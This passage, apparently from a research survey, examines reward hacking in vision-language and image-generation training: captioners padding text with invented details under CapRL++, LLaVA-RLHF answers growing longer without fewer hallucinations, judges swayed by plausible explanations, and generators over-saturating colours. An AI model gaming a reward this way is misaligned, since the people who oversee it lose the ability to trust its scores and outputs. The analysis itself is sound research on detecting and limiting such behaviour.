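On 50 pictures, human raters preferred the repaired model's captions to the CIDEr-tuned model's by 51% to 31%, but to the imitation model's by only 49% to 42%, with the rest ties. This hints that raters liked the CIDEr-tuned captions less than the imitation model's, although the CIDEr-tuned captions scored almost 15 points higher on CIDEr. The raters never compared the two directly, and 50 pictures is a small sample. They also did not see captions from the version without the grammar term.

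### Rewarding a caption for the questions it answers

In *CapRL++*, Yang, Xing and colleagues (2026) reward captions for usefulness instead of similarity. The policy writes a caption, and a language model that cannot see the picture answers multiple-choice questions from the caption alone. If the caption mentions a red frisbee, the model can answer a question about the frisbee's colour. The reward is the share of correct answers over eight draws from the picture's questions, with the options shuffled each time. Larger models write the questions beforehand, and a filter keeps only the ones that a vision-language model answers correctly with the picture and wrongly without it.

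Training with GRPO on this reward raised Qwen2.5-VL-3B's average score on a set of benchmarks from 39.9 to 48.3, the same as that of a 72-billion-parameter model. The benchmarks closely resemble the reward, because they also have a language model answer questions from captions.

Yang and colleagues call the answers a target that is hard to hack, but they found that captions kept getting longer during training. The policy isn't shown the questions, so each extra detail might answer one of them, while repetition and irrelevant remarks don't lower the score. Adding a detail can raise the expected score even when the detail is more likely to be wrong than right. Suppose a question about the colour of an awning has four options. If the caption leaves the colour out, the answering model guesses and is right about a quarter of the time. If the caption names a colour with a 40% chance of being correct,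 the expected score on that question rises from 0.25 to 0.40.

To limit length, Yang and colleagues add a term that is 1 for captions of up to 2,048 tokens and falls linearly to 0 at 3,072. For videos, they also add a format term. Half of it is the share of timestamps that are valid (an event can't end before it starts), and the other half depends on whether the events are in order. A caption whose only timestamp is valid therefore gets full marks on this term. The format term doesn't check timestamps against the video or limit caption length.

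This example uses their length formula with an invented weight of 0.5. A photograph of a street market has eight questions with four options each. A short, accurate caption contains the answers to five of them, and the answering model picks at random for the other three, for an expected accuracy of (5 + 0.75)/8 = 0.72. A padded caption repeats its description of the scene several times and includes a few stalls that aren't in the photograph, but it contains the answers to seven questions.

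| Caption | Tokens | Accuracy | Length term | Total reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short and accurate | 200 | 0.72 | 1 | 1.22 |
| Padded | 2,560 | 0.91 | 0.5 | 1.16 |
| Padded, cut to fit | 2,000 | 0.91 | 1 | 1.41 |

Without the length term, the padded caption scores 0.19 higher than the short one. With it, the short caption scores slightly higher than a padded caption that runs past the limit, but a padded caption of 2,000 tokens still scores highest, because every caption under 2,048 tokens gets the same length reward. The result also depends on the length term's weight, which Yang and colleagues do not state. In this example, any weight below 0.375 would leave even the longest caption with a higher score than the short one.

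The penalty would lower the reward for useful detail whenever an accurate description needs more than 2,048 tokens, as it might for a page of small print, a railway timetable or a long video. An accurate 2,560-token caption that answered seven questions would get the same 1.16 as the padded one. *CIDEr-R* (2021) makes a related objection to CIDEr-D's length penalty, which treats a given difference in length the same for short and long human captions, and proposes a penalty that gives longer captions more leeway. VLM-R1's penalty on surplus boxes could adjust to each picture because the annotations gave the true number of objects, but Yang and colleagues' reward has no equivalent figure for how long a caption should be.

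### What the ablations measured

When Yang and colleagues trained without the length term, more than 30% of answers became so long that the system cut them off. With the term, length settled into a stable range, and sampling during training was about 9% faster. The shorter captions had comparable scores on several video benchmarks, so much of the extra text had been redundant. Yang and colleagues report no run without the format term, so its effect is unknown.

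They also varied the number of questions per picture. One question raised the average on five image benchmarks from 40.6 to 48.0, and three raised it only slightly more, to 48.5. Drawing one answer instead of eight lowered the average from 48.3 to 47.3. They attribute this drop to the answering model's preference for options in certain positions.

None of these tests measures whether the captions are true. Separate evaluations of accuracy show that video captions became less accurate even with the length term in place.

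| Video test | Recall before | Recall after | Precision before | Precision after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dream-1K | 33.4 | 45.4 | 89.4 | 82.3 |
| CaReBench, actions | 23.9 | 40.6 | 81.5 | 70.5 |
| CaReBench, objects | 29.9 | 54.8 | 80.3 | 70.6 |

Yang and colleagues attribute the lower precision partly to occasional hallucinations and partly to correct details that the reference captions leave out, but they don't report how much each contributes. On still images, a factuality score rose from 79.3 to 80.5, so the method doesn't inevitably cause this loss.

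*CCCaption* (2026) proposes scoring this trade-off directly. It breaks the picture and the caption into sets of facts, then measures completeness (how many of the picture's facts the caption covers) and correctness (how many of the caption's facts the picture supports). The invented market stalls would lower correctness at any length, while a long, accurate account of a timetable would not be penalised. Repeating a true fact should change neither score, so some limit on redundancy would still be useful.

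### How closely this matches verbose chatbots

Yang and colleagues also trained captioners against two models acting as judges. With Qwen2.5-VL-3B as the judge, the policy learned to write long passages only weakly connected to the picture, because the judge gave higher scores to verbose captions. This closely resembles the language-model failure. The other judge, UnifiedReward, had been trained on short captions written for image generators, and captions shrank until the policy wrote only ":description". Both failures come from a learned evaluator's length bias, and the direction of that bias depends on the evaluator's training data.

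The growth in caption length under the question-answering reward has a different cause. A longer caption answers more questions, so it earns a higher reward even if the answering model has no bias toward long text. A perfect answering model would not remove this incentive, whereas a better judge might fix a chatbot's verbosity. The mechanism is closer to that of Pinto and colleagues' recall reward for detection, which did not penalise boxes that matched no object. GRPO's length bias, which Zhou and colleagues found in models that locate items on a screen, may have added to the growth, but Yang and colleagues did not test for it.

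Whether extra length is a fault also depends more on the use for captions than for chat replies. Yang and colleagues mainly want captions as training data for other models, and theirs worked better than two existing collections, even when the pictures were the same. A blind person listening to a description of a photograph has different needs, since a caption just under the 2,048-token limit would take roughly ten minutes to read aloud at an ordinary speaking pace.

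## LLaVA-RLHF: a reward model that missed hallucinations

In *Aligning Large Multimodal Models with Factually Augmented RLHF*, Sun, Shen and colleagues (2023) used RLHF to train LLaVA, an assistant that answers questions about pictures, to reduce hallucinations, which are statements that the picture does not support. They fitted a reward model to human choices, whereas Yang and colleagues scored captions with existing models. In early runs, the reward model sometimes failed to detect the hallucinations it was meant to penalise.

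### Ten thousand human choices

LLaVA connects CLIP's image encoder to a language model, Vicuna. A text-only version of GPT-4 wrote LLaVA's training conversations from captions and lists of object boxes, without seeing the pictures, so some of the conversations contained hallucinations. Sun and colleagues began with SFT on 98,000 of these conversations and about 122,000 examples based on human annotations.

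For the preference data, crowdworkers compared pairs of answers from the SFT model in 10,000 conversations, at a cost of about $3,000. They had to choose the answer with fewer hallucinations, and to consider helpfulness only if the two were tied. The choice was often difficult. In one example from the instructions, both descriptions of a shopping street are wrong, because one mentions parked vehicles and the other a man with an umbrella, neither of which is in the image. In another example, as printed in the paper, the label favours the first description of a cat, but according to the explanation the first description gets the paws wrong and the second is accurate.

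The reward model started as a copy of the SFT model and learned from the choices through the Bradley-Terry formula. Its score combined accuracy and helpfulness. The researchers then trained the policy using PPO with a KL penalty (β = 0.1) on about 72,000 prompts: 50,000 questions from LLaVA conversations, 12,000 multiple-choice questions and 10,000 yes-or-no questions. They used only the first question from each conversation, because later turns might build on an earlier hallucination.

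### A judge built from the model it judges

Sun and colleagues attribute the missed hallucinations to the SFT model, which was poor at relating text to images. The reward model inherited this weakness.

Suppose the encoder produces almost the same numbers for plain toast as for toast with jam. The reward model must then give an answer the same score for both pictures. If people preferred "the jam is strawberry" to "there is no jam" for nine in ten such pictures, the reward model fits their choices best by scoring the strawberry answer ln 9, or about 2.2 points, higher. It does so even for the tenth picture, where people did not prefer that answer. Collecting more human comparisons would give a more precise estimate of the ratio, but it could not restore a detail that the encoder had lost.

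Reinforcement learning amplifies this statistical lean. In theory, the policy that maximises reward minus the KL penalty multiplies each answer's starting probability by a factor proportional to e^(r/β). With β = 0.1, a lead of 2.2 points multiplies the odds of the strawberry answer by e^22, or about 3.6 billion. Real training stops far short of that optimum but moves towards it, so a policy that began by giving both answers some of the time would learn to mention jam every time.

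The strawberry answer is ordinary, unlike the unfamiliar outputs that Gao and colleagues blame for most over-optimisation. It is also likely under the starting policy, so a KL penalty does little to discourage it.

Sun and colleagues also trained a 7-billion-parameter policy against a 13-billion-parameter reward model that used sharper images (336 pixels square instead of 256). Compared with a 7-billion-parameter reward model, this raised the policy's general helpfulness score from 87.8 to 93.4, but its score on a hallucination benchmark stayed at 1.8 out of 6.

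### Captions and answers for the judge

The fix, Factually Augmented RLHF (Fact-RLHF), gives the reward model information that the policy does not have. For most questions, the reward model receives five human-written captions of the image along with the answer. For multiple-choice questions, it receives three written explanations of the correct choice instead. If no caption mentions jam, the reward model can give the strawberry answer a lower score even if it cannot identify what is on the toast from the image. Sun and colleagues retrained the reward model on the same human choices with these texts included.

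Captions cover only what their writers thought worth mentioning. If no caption mentions an elephant, the image probably doesn't contain one, but captions could easily omit a handbag in the background. A reward model that relies too heavily on captions might also penalise true details that none of them mention.

Two rules supplement the learned score. A correct choice on a question with a known answer earns 2 points. Length changes the reward by the number of tokens divided by 896, times a coefficient that depends on the kind of question:

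| Question | Coefficient | Effect of 100 extra tokens |
|---|---|---|
| General | −10 | −1.1 |
| Detailed description | −40 | −4.5 |
| Complex reasoning | +2.5 | +0.3 |

The researchers added the length term because RLHF made answers longer, and longer answers tended to contain more hallucinations. In their published settings, though, the term rewards longer answers to reasoning questions.

The table below compares 7-billion-parameter policies. GPT-4 grades LLaVA-Bench answers for general quality, on a scale where its own text-only answers count as 100. MMHal-Bench has 96 questions written to make the original LLaVA hallucinate, and GPT-4 grades each answer from 0 to 6. POPE consists of questions about whether particular objects are in the picture, and MMBench tests general ability with multiple-choice questions.

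| Training | LLaVA-Bench | MMHal-Bench | POPE | MMBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | 86.3 | 1.8 | 82.7 | 52.1 |
| RLHF, 13B reward model | 93.4 | 1.8 | 82.7 | 48.9 |
| Fact-RLHF, 13B reward model | 94.1 | 2.1 | 81.5 | 51.4 |

Ordinary RLHF improved general quality by seven points but did not reduce hallucination. Sun and colleagues explain that the policy exploited the reward model by writing longer answers instead of more accurate ones. Fact-RLHF raised the MMHal-Bench score, but the comparison does not separate the effect of the captions from that of the two rules, so a simple length penalty may account for some of the gain.

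The improvement is also smaller than it seems. MMHal-Bench gives an answer with a hallucination 0, 1 or 2, depending on how informative it is, and an answer without one 3 to 6. The score can therefore rise without any fall in hallucinations, and the detailed results show that this happened.

| Model | Score | Answers with hallucinations |
|---|---|---|
| 7B, SFT | 1.76 | 67% |
| 7B, Fact-RLHF | 2.05 | 68% |
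| 13B, SFT | 2.43 | 55% |
| 13B, Fact-RLHF | 2.53 | 57% |

The increases come from one or two answers out of 96, so the rate is best read as unchanged. Sun and colleagues' claim that Fact-RLHF effectively minimises hallucinated outputs goes beyond this evidence. One of their own examples also weakens the claim. When asked where a photograph was taken, the SFT model said the Houston airport. After Fact-RLHF, the model named the baggage claim area of George Bush Intercontinental, although the reference answer gives only an airport in Houston, inferred from a welcome sign. The researchers present the longer answer as more helpful.

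Sun and colleagues also used the augmented reward model to discard the worst 30%, 50% or 70% of LLaVA's training conversations. Models trained on the rest did no better on hallucination, and they give the reward model's limitations as one possible reason.

### Correcting words instead of ranking answers

A ranking shows the reward model which of two long answers people prefer, but not which words made them prefer it. Yu, Yao and colleagues (2023) argue in *RLHF-V* that this leaves room for reward hacking. They divide the difference between a preferred and a rejected answer into three parts: the quality people care about, superficial features that happen to go with it, and random variation in wording. A model can learn the superficial features, such as length, and neglect the quality.

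Their annotators therefore rewrote only the wrong parts of an answer. If a description mentions two chairs and the room has one, the annotator changes "two chairs" to "a chair". The original and corrected answers form a pair that differs in little except accuracy. The dataset has 1,400 such pairs, with an average of 64 words and 2.65 corrections per answer.

No separate reward model learns from these pairs. Direct Preference Optimization (DPO) derives a reward from the policy itself:

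implicit reward = β log( π(y | x) / π_start(y | x) )

Here π_start is the starting model, and training widens the gap in implicit reward between the preferred and rejected answers. Yu, Yao and colleagues gave corrected words five times the weight of the others. In a 64-word answer with eight corrected words, those eight would carry 42% of the total weight instead of 12.5%.

They tested the method on Muffin, a 13-billion-parameter model, and had people mark the hallucinations in 146 answers. The share of answers with invented or misidentified objects fell from 33.6% to 21.9%, the 34.8% relative reduction reported in the paper's abstract. The share with any kind of hallucination fell from 74.7% to 55.5%, a relative reduction of about a quarter.

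The corrections account for only part of this improvement. Before using them, the researchers trained Muffin on VQAv2, a set of questions about pictures with short human answers, and that alone lowered the overall rate to 65.1%, half of the total improvement. But it did not reduce object hallucinations, so the corrections seem responsible for that reduction. With 200 corrections, the model hallucinated about as often as one trained on 2,200 of Sun and colleagues' rankings.

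Yu, Yao and colleagues also checked MMHal-Bench answers by hand, because they found that GPT-4 missed hallucinations when the list of objects in the picture was incomplete. People found hallucinations in 65.6% of LLaVA-RLHF's answers and 70.8% of the original LLaVA's, which suggests that LLaVA-RLHF's training as a whole brought a modest improvement. GPT-4 had found hallucinations in only 57% of answers from the 13-billion-parameter version of LLaVA-RLHF.

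### Preference training without the picture

A model trained with DPO can still learn preferences that have nothing to do with the image, even though DPO has no separate reward model that could miss errors. In *mDPO*, Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2024) trained Bunny, a 3-billion-parameter model, on 10,000 preference pairs, then repeated the training with every image removed. The model trained without images scored about the same on MMHal-Bench, or slightly better.

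Both answers in a pair refer to the same picture. If the preferred answers tend to be more cautious or better organised, the policy can learn to tell them apart by their wording alone, since the DPO loss doesn't require it to use the picture. More data of the same kind did not help.

The remedy adds a second comparison that keeps the question and answer the same and changes only the image. The policy must give the answer a higher implicit reward with the original image than with a small random crop of it. A policy that ignores the image gives both the same reward, so it cannot reduce this part of the loss. A third term stops the preferred answer from becoming less likely than it was before training, which ordinary DPO allows as long as the rejected answer's likelihood falls further.

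The first two columns of the table come from MMHal-Bench. The third is the share of detailed descriptions that mention an object not in the picture. The last, from the AMBER benchmark, is the share of objects in the picture that the model's descriptions mention.

| Bunny | Score | Answers with hallucinations | Invented objects | Objects covered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 2.11 | 58% | 43.0% | 75.6% |
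| DPO | 2.28 | 56% | 44.3% | 74.1% |
| mDPO | 2.96 | 42% | 27.0% | 67.4% |

mDPO lowered the hallucination rate, and domain experts judged its answers as good as or better than DPO's in 89% of cases. The largest gain was on questions with a false premise, such as asking the colour of an object that is not in the image, where the score rose from 1.50 with DPO to 4.17 with mDPO. Some of the improvement may come from the model saying less, since it also mentioned fewer of the objects that were in the image. Wang, Zhou and colleagues consider that loss minor.

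Removing the image comparison while keeping the third term raised the rate of invented objects to 40.3%, so the comparison accounted for most of the improvement. Using an unrelated picture instead of a crop as the worse image also raised the rate, to 40.7%, presumably because the policy can spot a complete mismatch without attending to detail. On the 7-billion-parameter LLaVA-1.5, ordinary DPO raised the MMHal-Bench hallucination rate from 57% to 65%, while mDPO lowered it to 54%.

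Cropping had the opposite effect in RLHF-V, which reported that random crops during training increased hallucinations because the text could then describe objects outside the frame. mDPO uses the same mismatch between image and text as a negative example during training.

### How well reward models judge pictures now

Researchers now test multimodal judges directly by giving them a picture, a question and two answers and checking whether they choose the answer people preferred. *VL-RewardBench* (2024) found that GPT-4o chose correctly 65.4% of the time, while strong open models scored close to chance. Most errors were in basic perception rather than reasoning. Training a 7-billion-parameter model specifically to judge raised its accuracy by 14.7 points.

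More recent results on the same benchmark vary widely. *Learning What Matters* (2026) lists these accuracies:

| Judge | Hallucination | General questions |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 34.5 | 41.7 |
| MM-RLHF-Reward (7B) | 50.5 | 45.0 |
| IXC-2.5-Reward (7B) | 65.3 | 80.1 |
| GPT-4o | 67.6 | 49.1 |
| Skywork-VL-Reward (7B) | 79.8 | 65.8 |

The best judge of general questions ranks only third at detecting hallucinations, so a good overall score is a poor guide to whether a reward model would have helped LLaVA-RLHF. GPT-4o mini does worse than chance at this, which suggests that something about the hallucinated answers leads it to favour them. A policy trained against such a judge would, more often than not, be rewarded for hallucinating.

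*MJ1* (2026) cites accuracies of 70% to 76% for Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5, and about 64% for the best open models, on Multimodal RewardBench 2, a newer test that also covers edited images. Small differences on such tests can be due to chance. MM-RLHF-RewardBench, a common benchmark, has 170 samples according to *DT2IT-MRM* (2026), so an accuracy of 70% has a margin of error of about seven points.

Even a correct choice does not prove that the judge used the picture. In *When Vision-Language Models Judge Without Seeing*, Zou, Sridhar and colleagues (2026) removed the images from two benchmarks, and accuracy fell by at most four points. On one of them, GPT-4o's accuracy fell from 66.5% to 65.5%. The benchmarks may partly explain this, since a judge can score 65% on that one from the text alone.

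The rest comes from what the judges prefer. Zou and colleagues separated the pairs in which people chose the more informative answer from those in which they chose the less informative one, usually because the other was wrong. On the first benchmark, four judges were 41 to 60 points less accurate on the second group. In one example, the question was what a park is called, but the picture does not show the name. The judge chose an answer with an invented name, although the same model, when asked directly, replied that the name could not be determined. Unlike in the toast example, the model could perceive the relevant fact, but it did not use it when judging. Making the two answers equally long reduced GPT-4o's gap from 59 points to 45, so length explains only part of it.

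Their fix resembles Fact-RLHF. The judge first rewrites the candidate answers to agree with the picture, then compares each candidate with the corrected text. This cut the bias by up to 17% and raised accuracy by up to 9.8%. Because the judge writes its own reference text, the method can recover details the model detects but neglects, though not those it misses entirely. Human captions can supply both kinds of detail.

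Explanations also sway judges. In *A Plausible Explanation Is Enough to Mislead Multimodal Judges*, Cai, Wang and colleagues (2026) asked 14 models to accept or reject single answers about pictures, with and without a supporting explanation.

| Average over 14 judges | No explanation | Plain explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers accepted | 57.6% | 70.3% |
| Right answers accepted | 76.7% | 87.4% |

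Judges accepted a wrong answer with an explanation almost as often as a right answer without one. They became more lenient in general, and their ability to tell right from wrong did not clearly change. Overall accuracy fell by less than two points, so the change would be hard to notice from accuracy alone. Deliberately persuasive arguments worked no better on average than plain ones, and irrelevant generic text made judges slightly stricter.

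Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.6 Luna instead rejected more wrong answers when an explanation came with them, although Luna was misled on a separate set of questions. Cai and colleagues did not train a policy against these judges. If someone did, adding a plausible explanation to every answer would raise the average reward even if the answers did not improve, much as longer answers did for LLaVA-RLHF.

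### Satellite images, masks and depth maps

A reward model can do well on held-out comparisons and still be a poor training target. *Quality-Driven Curation of Remote Sensing Vision-Language Data via Learned Scoring Models* (Muhtar, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) introduces ScoreRS, a reward model for satellite images. Most of the preferences it learned from came from other AI models, and human experts agreed with GPT-4o's choices in 926 of 1,000 sampled caption pairs. ScoreRS picked the preferred text in 93% of held-out pairs. But when the researchers used PPO to train a vision-language model to raise its ScoreRS score, the model's average scene-classification accuracy fell from 84.6% to 81.6%, and most other results fell too. The researchers suspect poor training settings or reward hacking, but did not establish which.

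A different reward worked better. For open questions, they compared the ScoreRS score of the policy's answer with that of a reference answer:

reward = 1 − e^(−0.2 × lead over the reference), or 0 if there is no lead

A lead of 5 points gives a reward of 0.63 and a lead of 20 gives 0.98, so the policy gains little by pushing the score very high. The cap also stops the learned score from outweighing the 0-or-1 reward for questions with definite answers. With GRPO and this reward, accuracy on a test of satellite-image knowledge rose from 66.3% to 69.1%, whereas training on the definite questions alone lowered it to 65.7%. The algorithm and the reward both changed, so the cap may not explain the whole difference from the PPO run.

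For questions with definite answers, including those that ask for a bounding box, Muhtar and colleagues built preference pairs without a judge. They took the dataset's answer as the preferred one and a model's wrong answer as the rejected one. These pairs add no human opinion beyond the dataset's annotations.

To be useful, human preferences about masks or depth maps would have to add something that annotations or sensors lack, and they would probably be less reliable than preferences about sentences. An annotator can check a single claim such as "A man is holding an umbrella" at a glance, but checking a mask means judging every pixel. If a mask of a 100-by-100-pixel object is one pixel too wide on every side, its area is 4% too large, which few people would notice at normal size but which could matter to a doctor tracking a tumour. Most crowdworkers also lack the medical training needed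 to judge a tumour's outline at all.

Depth is harder still, because a single photograph does not show the scale of a scene. A toy car close to the camera and a real one further away can look the same. A person can tell that the pavement is nearer than the house behind it, but not whether the house is 20 or 25 metres away. A car's braking system may need that distance, which a laser scanner can measure directly. An annotator choosing between two coloured depth maps might favour the one with smoother surfaces and crisper edges, and a reward model would learn that preference.

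Annotators could make corrections like those in RLHF-V by redrawing the faulty part of a mask instead of ranking two versions. The corrected mask could then serve as the reference for computing IoU, without a reward model.

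## Image generators trained on learned human preferences

Image generators turn text prompts into pictures and do not perceive anything, but their training is relevant here because researchers have trained them on scores fitted to people's choices between pictures. Researchers could use the same method to train models that colour or repair photographs, and those models would probably face similar problems.

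Many generators start from random noise and remove it in steps. GRPO generates a group of pictures and reinforces the steps that produced the ones a reward model scores above the group's average. Two common reward models, HPS (Human Preference Score) and PickScore, are versions of CLIP fine-tuned on human choices.

### Saturated colours and bent rackets

Hong, Kao and colleagues (2026) compared four rewards in *Understanding Reward Hacking in Text-to-Image Reinforcement Learning*. They trained Janus-Pro, an open model available with 1 or 7 billion parameters, for about 3,000 steps.

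| Reward | What it measures | Change in the pictures |
|---|---|---|
| HPS | Predicted human preference | Vivid, over-saturated colours |
| Grounding DINO | Whether an object detector finds what the prompt asked for | Simple scenes centred on the objects |
| ORM | Whether a vision-language model judges that picture and prompt match | Simple scenes centred on the objects |
| HPS and Grounding DINO | Both | Still over-saturated |

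Training on a single reward raised that reward's score but lowered scores of a different kind. Training on HPS also raised a separate aesthetic score, but the pictures matched their prompts less well, and the metrics began to collapse soon after 1,200 steps. Training on Grounding DINO or ORM lowered the preference and aesthetic scores.

All four rewards also led to deformed objects, such as bent tennis rackets, duplicated limbs and a human body merged with a bear's head. Hong and colleagues collected 202 pairs of pictures to test whether reward models penalise such artefacts. The two pictures in each pair had the same prompt, and people had labelled one as clean and the other as containing artefacts.

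| Score | Clean picture higher | Tie | Picture with artefacts higher |
|---|---|---|---|
| HPS | 108 | 0 | 94 |
| Aesthetic Score | 84 | 0 | 118 |
| Grounding DINO | 46 | 143 | 13 |
| ORM | 39 | 149 | 14 |
| ImageReward | 133 | 7 | 62 |
| ArtifactReward (new) | 161 | 2 | 39 |

For the prompt "a photo of a handbag left of a toaster", HPS gave the clean picture 0.227 and the one with artefacts 0.290. Over all the pairs, though, HPS performed at about chance level, and Grounding DINO and ORM usually gave both pictures the same score. Hong and colleagues describe the deformities as a loophole that the policy exploits, but the table suggests that the rewards they trained on mostly ignored deformities instead of favouring them. The policy therefore lost no reward when hands and rackets degraded as it learned to produce brighter colours or more recognisable objects.

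### A reward for pictures without artefacts

The proposed safeguard, ArtifactReward, asks a vision-language model (Qwen2.5-VL-7B) whether a picture contains unrealistic artefacts:

reward = P(no) / (P(yes) + P(no))

The researchers improved the question without changing the model's parameters. They started with one plain sentence and about 200 labelled pictures. An automatic procedure collected the pictures that the model misjudged, used them to generate new wordings, and kept the wordings that produced answers closest to the labels. The final question mentions irregular lighting, object placement and blending errors, and includes an instruction to disregard deliberate artistic styles.

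Hong and colleagues then added ArtifactReward to each of the original rewards and trained again. The table shows GPT-4o's grades for the pictures on WISE, a benchmark of prompts that require some general knowledge.

| Reward | Realism, 1B | Aesthetics, 1B | Realism, 7B | Aesthetics, 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 0.36 | 0.38 | 0.55 | 0.55 |
| HPS | 0.45 | 0.61 | 0.47 | 0.65 |
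| HPS + ArtifactReward | 0.58 | 0.55 | 0.66 | 0.58 |
| Grounding DINO | 0.41 | 0.44 | 0.52 | 0.54 |
| Grounding DINO + ArtifactReward | 0.56 | 0.51 | 0.63 | 0.55 |
| ORM | 0.48 | 0.51 | 0.58 | 0.60 |
| ORM + ArtifactReward | 0.56 | 0.51 | 0.64 | 0.58 |

ArtifactReward raised realism in every comparison. It lowered the aesthetic grade of the HPS-trained models, which Hong and colleagues attribute to less exaggerated colour.

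GPT-4o graded the small model's pictures as more realistic after HPS training without the safeguard, despite the artefacts, but graded the larger model's pictures as less realistic. Whether the training did net harm depended on the starting model, because a weak generator can improve more from a flawed reward.

AI models did all the benchmark grading. ArtifactReward scored the wrong picture higher in about one in five pairs. Longer training could teach a policy to produce the artefacts that ArtifactReward misses.

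### Where the scores part

*MEND* (Saini, Birkbeck and colleagues, 2026) tracked several metrics while training Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, an open image generator, with a single score as the reward. In one run, that score came from the LAION aesthetic predictor, a network that rates how attractive a picture is. In the table, CLIPScore measures how well the picture matches its prompt, and HPSv3 is a newer preference score.

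| Updates | Aesthetic score (the reward) | PickScore | HPSv3 | CLIPScore |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5.16 | 20.62 | −6.58 | 0.239 |
| 50 | 8.84 | 19.90 | −5.90 | 0.155 |
| 100 | 9.35 | 18.91 | −6.28 | 0.123 |
| 150 | 9.53 | 18.58 | −6.76 | 0.107 |
| 200 | 9.66 | 18.43 | −6.71 | 0.099 |

The reward had already diverged from PickScore and CLIPScore at the first measurement, at update 50. HPSv3 rose slightly, then fell below its starting value, much like the over-optimisation curve in language models. The aesthetic predictor rates a picture without using the prompt, so the policy could ignore the prompt without losing reward. Similarly, the colourfulness reward in Google's 2023 tests did not depend on the true colours.

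Training on PickScore, which does depend on the prompt, was much less harmful. After 200 updates, PickScore had risen to 23.78, and the other metrics of quality and prompt match were all above their starting values. HPSv3 was still rising slowly at that point, but in a second PickScore run it peaked at update 60 while PickScore kept rising. It is therefore hard to predict when the metrics will diverge, even for a single reward.

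MEND uses the gradient of the reward, which shows how to change each picture to raise its score. The 2024 paper *Large-scale Reinforcement Learning for Diffusion Models* suggests that gradient methods are more prone to reward hacking than ordinary reinforcement learning, and reports that they often produced over-detailed pictures with fine-grained noise. The divergence might therefore come later with GRPO.

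These metrics are substitutes for human judgement, and they can miss problems that are obvious to people. In *Pref-GRPO*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2025) trained another generator, FLUX.1-dev, on HPSv2. Judging by eye, they found that image quality collapsed at around step 160, with severe over-saturation, while the HPSv2 score kept rising. Yet their results list a higher PickScore for the HPSv2-trained model than for the original (22.62 against 22.42), and higher ImageReward and aesthetic scores. A second preference model is a weak check on the first if it also gives higher scores to strong colour.

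Gains on a learned score can also reflect real improvements. In *Z-Reward* (2026), professional annotators compared pictures without knowing which model had made them, and on balance preferred those from the model trained on the learned reward.

### KL penalties and where to apply them

KL penalties can limit reward hacking, but they can also slow learning. *GARDO* (He, Ye and colleagues, 2025) measured both effects on Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium. The reward came from GenEval, which uses an object detector to check the number, position and colour of the objects in a picture. The two GRPO runs below omit the usual division by the group's standard deviation. The HPSv3 values are not comparable with those from *MEND*.

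| Training, 2,000 steps | GenEval (the reward) | HPSv3 | Diversity |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.63 | 9.70 | 21.8 |
| GRPO, no KL penalty | 0.94 | 6.91 | 15.9 |
| GRPO, KL penalty (β = 0.01) | 0.81 | 10.17 | 21.7 |
| GARDO | 0.95 | 9.27 | 25.0 |

The penalty protected quality and variety but lowered task accuracy by 13 points. Longer training recovers accuracy but weakens the protection. With a different algorithm and β = 0.04, increasing training from 400 to 1,200 steps raised the GenEval score from 0.72 to 0.90 but lowered ImageReward from 1.14 to 0.89. This resembles Gao and colleagues' finding that the penalty did no more than early stopping would have.

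GARDO applies the penalty only to pictures whose reward looks suspicious. For each picture, it computes

uncertainty = share of the batch beaten on the reward − average share beaten on two other scores

The other scores are the aesthetic predictor and ImageReward. Suppose a picture beats 95% of its batch on GenEval but only 20% on aesthetics and 30% on ImageReward. The average of the last two is 25%, so the picture's uncertainty is 0.95 − 0.25 = 0.70, and its high reward probably came from making it worse in some other way. Only the 10% or so of pictures with the highest uncertainty receive the KL penalty. That percentage rises or falls during training when the average uncertainty moves outside its recent range.

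GARDO also helps the policy explore in two other ways. It regularly replaces the starting model in the KL penalty with a recent copy of the policy, so the penalty slows drift but does not permanently limit it. It also gives more weight to good images that differ from the others in their group.

GARDO reached the same GenEval score as training without a penalty and avoided most of the fall in HPSv3, though HPSv3 still ended below its starting value. Two of the metrics He and colleagues use to check for hacking also select which images to penalise, so HPSv3 and PickScore are better evidence. In a separate run that rewarded legible text, extending GARDO from 600 to 1,400 steps raised text accuracy from 0.92 to 0.96, while HPSv3 fell from 9.75 to 9.51. The GenEval and text rewards are both rule-based. He and colleagues also tested a learned preference reward, HPSv2, on FLUX.1-dev and report that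 GARDO gave a better trade-off than GRPO with a KL penalty.

### Several rewards at once

Combining rewards helps when they have different faults. In Hong and colleagues' experiments with the 7-billion-parameter Janus-Pro, the model's overall WISE score was 0.469 before training, 0.451 after training on HPS, 0.469 after training on Grounding DINO and 0.516 after training on both. But adding rewards together can't correct a fault that none of them penalises. HPS and Grounding DINO rarely penalise deformed objects, and the model trained on both produced them too.

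The balance between the rewards also matters. *Finite Difference Flow Optimization for RL Post-Training of Text-to-Image Models* (2026) reports that the objective easiest to quantify tended to dominate a combined assessment, and training largely neglected the vaguer ones. He et al. tried a reward that was 80% text accuracy, 10% aesthetics and 10% ImageReward. Text accuracy improved much more slowly than with GARDO, which uses the extra scores only to decide where the penalty applies.

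### Comparing pictures instead of scoring them

Wang and colleagues blame much of the hacking on GRPO's division by the standard deviation. Reward models often give similar pictures almost identical scores, and dividing by the resulting small standard deviation exaggerates the differences between them. *Pref-GRPO* therefore has a vision-language model compare every pair of pictures in a group, and uses each picture's share of wins as its reward.

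Their account of why this works is incomplete. GRPO also divides the win rates by their standard deviation, so the advantages have the same overall spread as before. But using win rates limits the benefit of an extreme score. Suppose seven of eight pictures score 0.33 and one garish picture scores 0.36. With raw scores, the garish picture's advantage is about +2.6. With win rates, if it wins all seven comparisons and the others form a clear ranking below it, its advantage is about +1.5, and exaggerating the colours further would not increase it.

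*AutoRubric-T2I* (2026) gives another reason to doubt that clustered scores are the only cause. In its training runs, PickScore had very low variance and HPSv3 had much higher variance, yet it reports declining picture quality under such scores in general.

Wang and colleagues also converted the scores of an existing reward model, UnifiedReward, into win rates to separate the effect of win rates from that of the new judge. Their own benchmark, UniGenBench, measures how well pictures follow detailed prompts.

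| Reward | UniGenBench | GenEval |
|---|---|---|
| None | 61.3 | 62.9 |
| HPSv2 score | 58.8 | 59.3 |
| UnifiedReward score | 63.6 | 67.3 |
| UnifiedReward win rate | 64.3 | 68.1 |
| *Pref-GRPO* (separate pairwise judge) | 69.5 | 70.5 |

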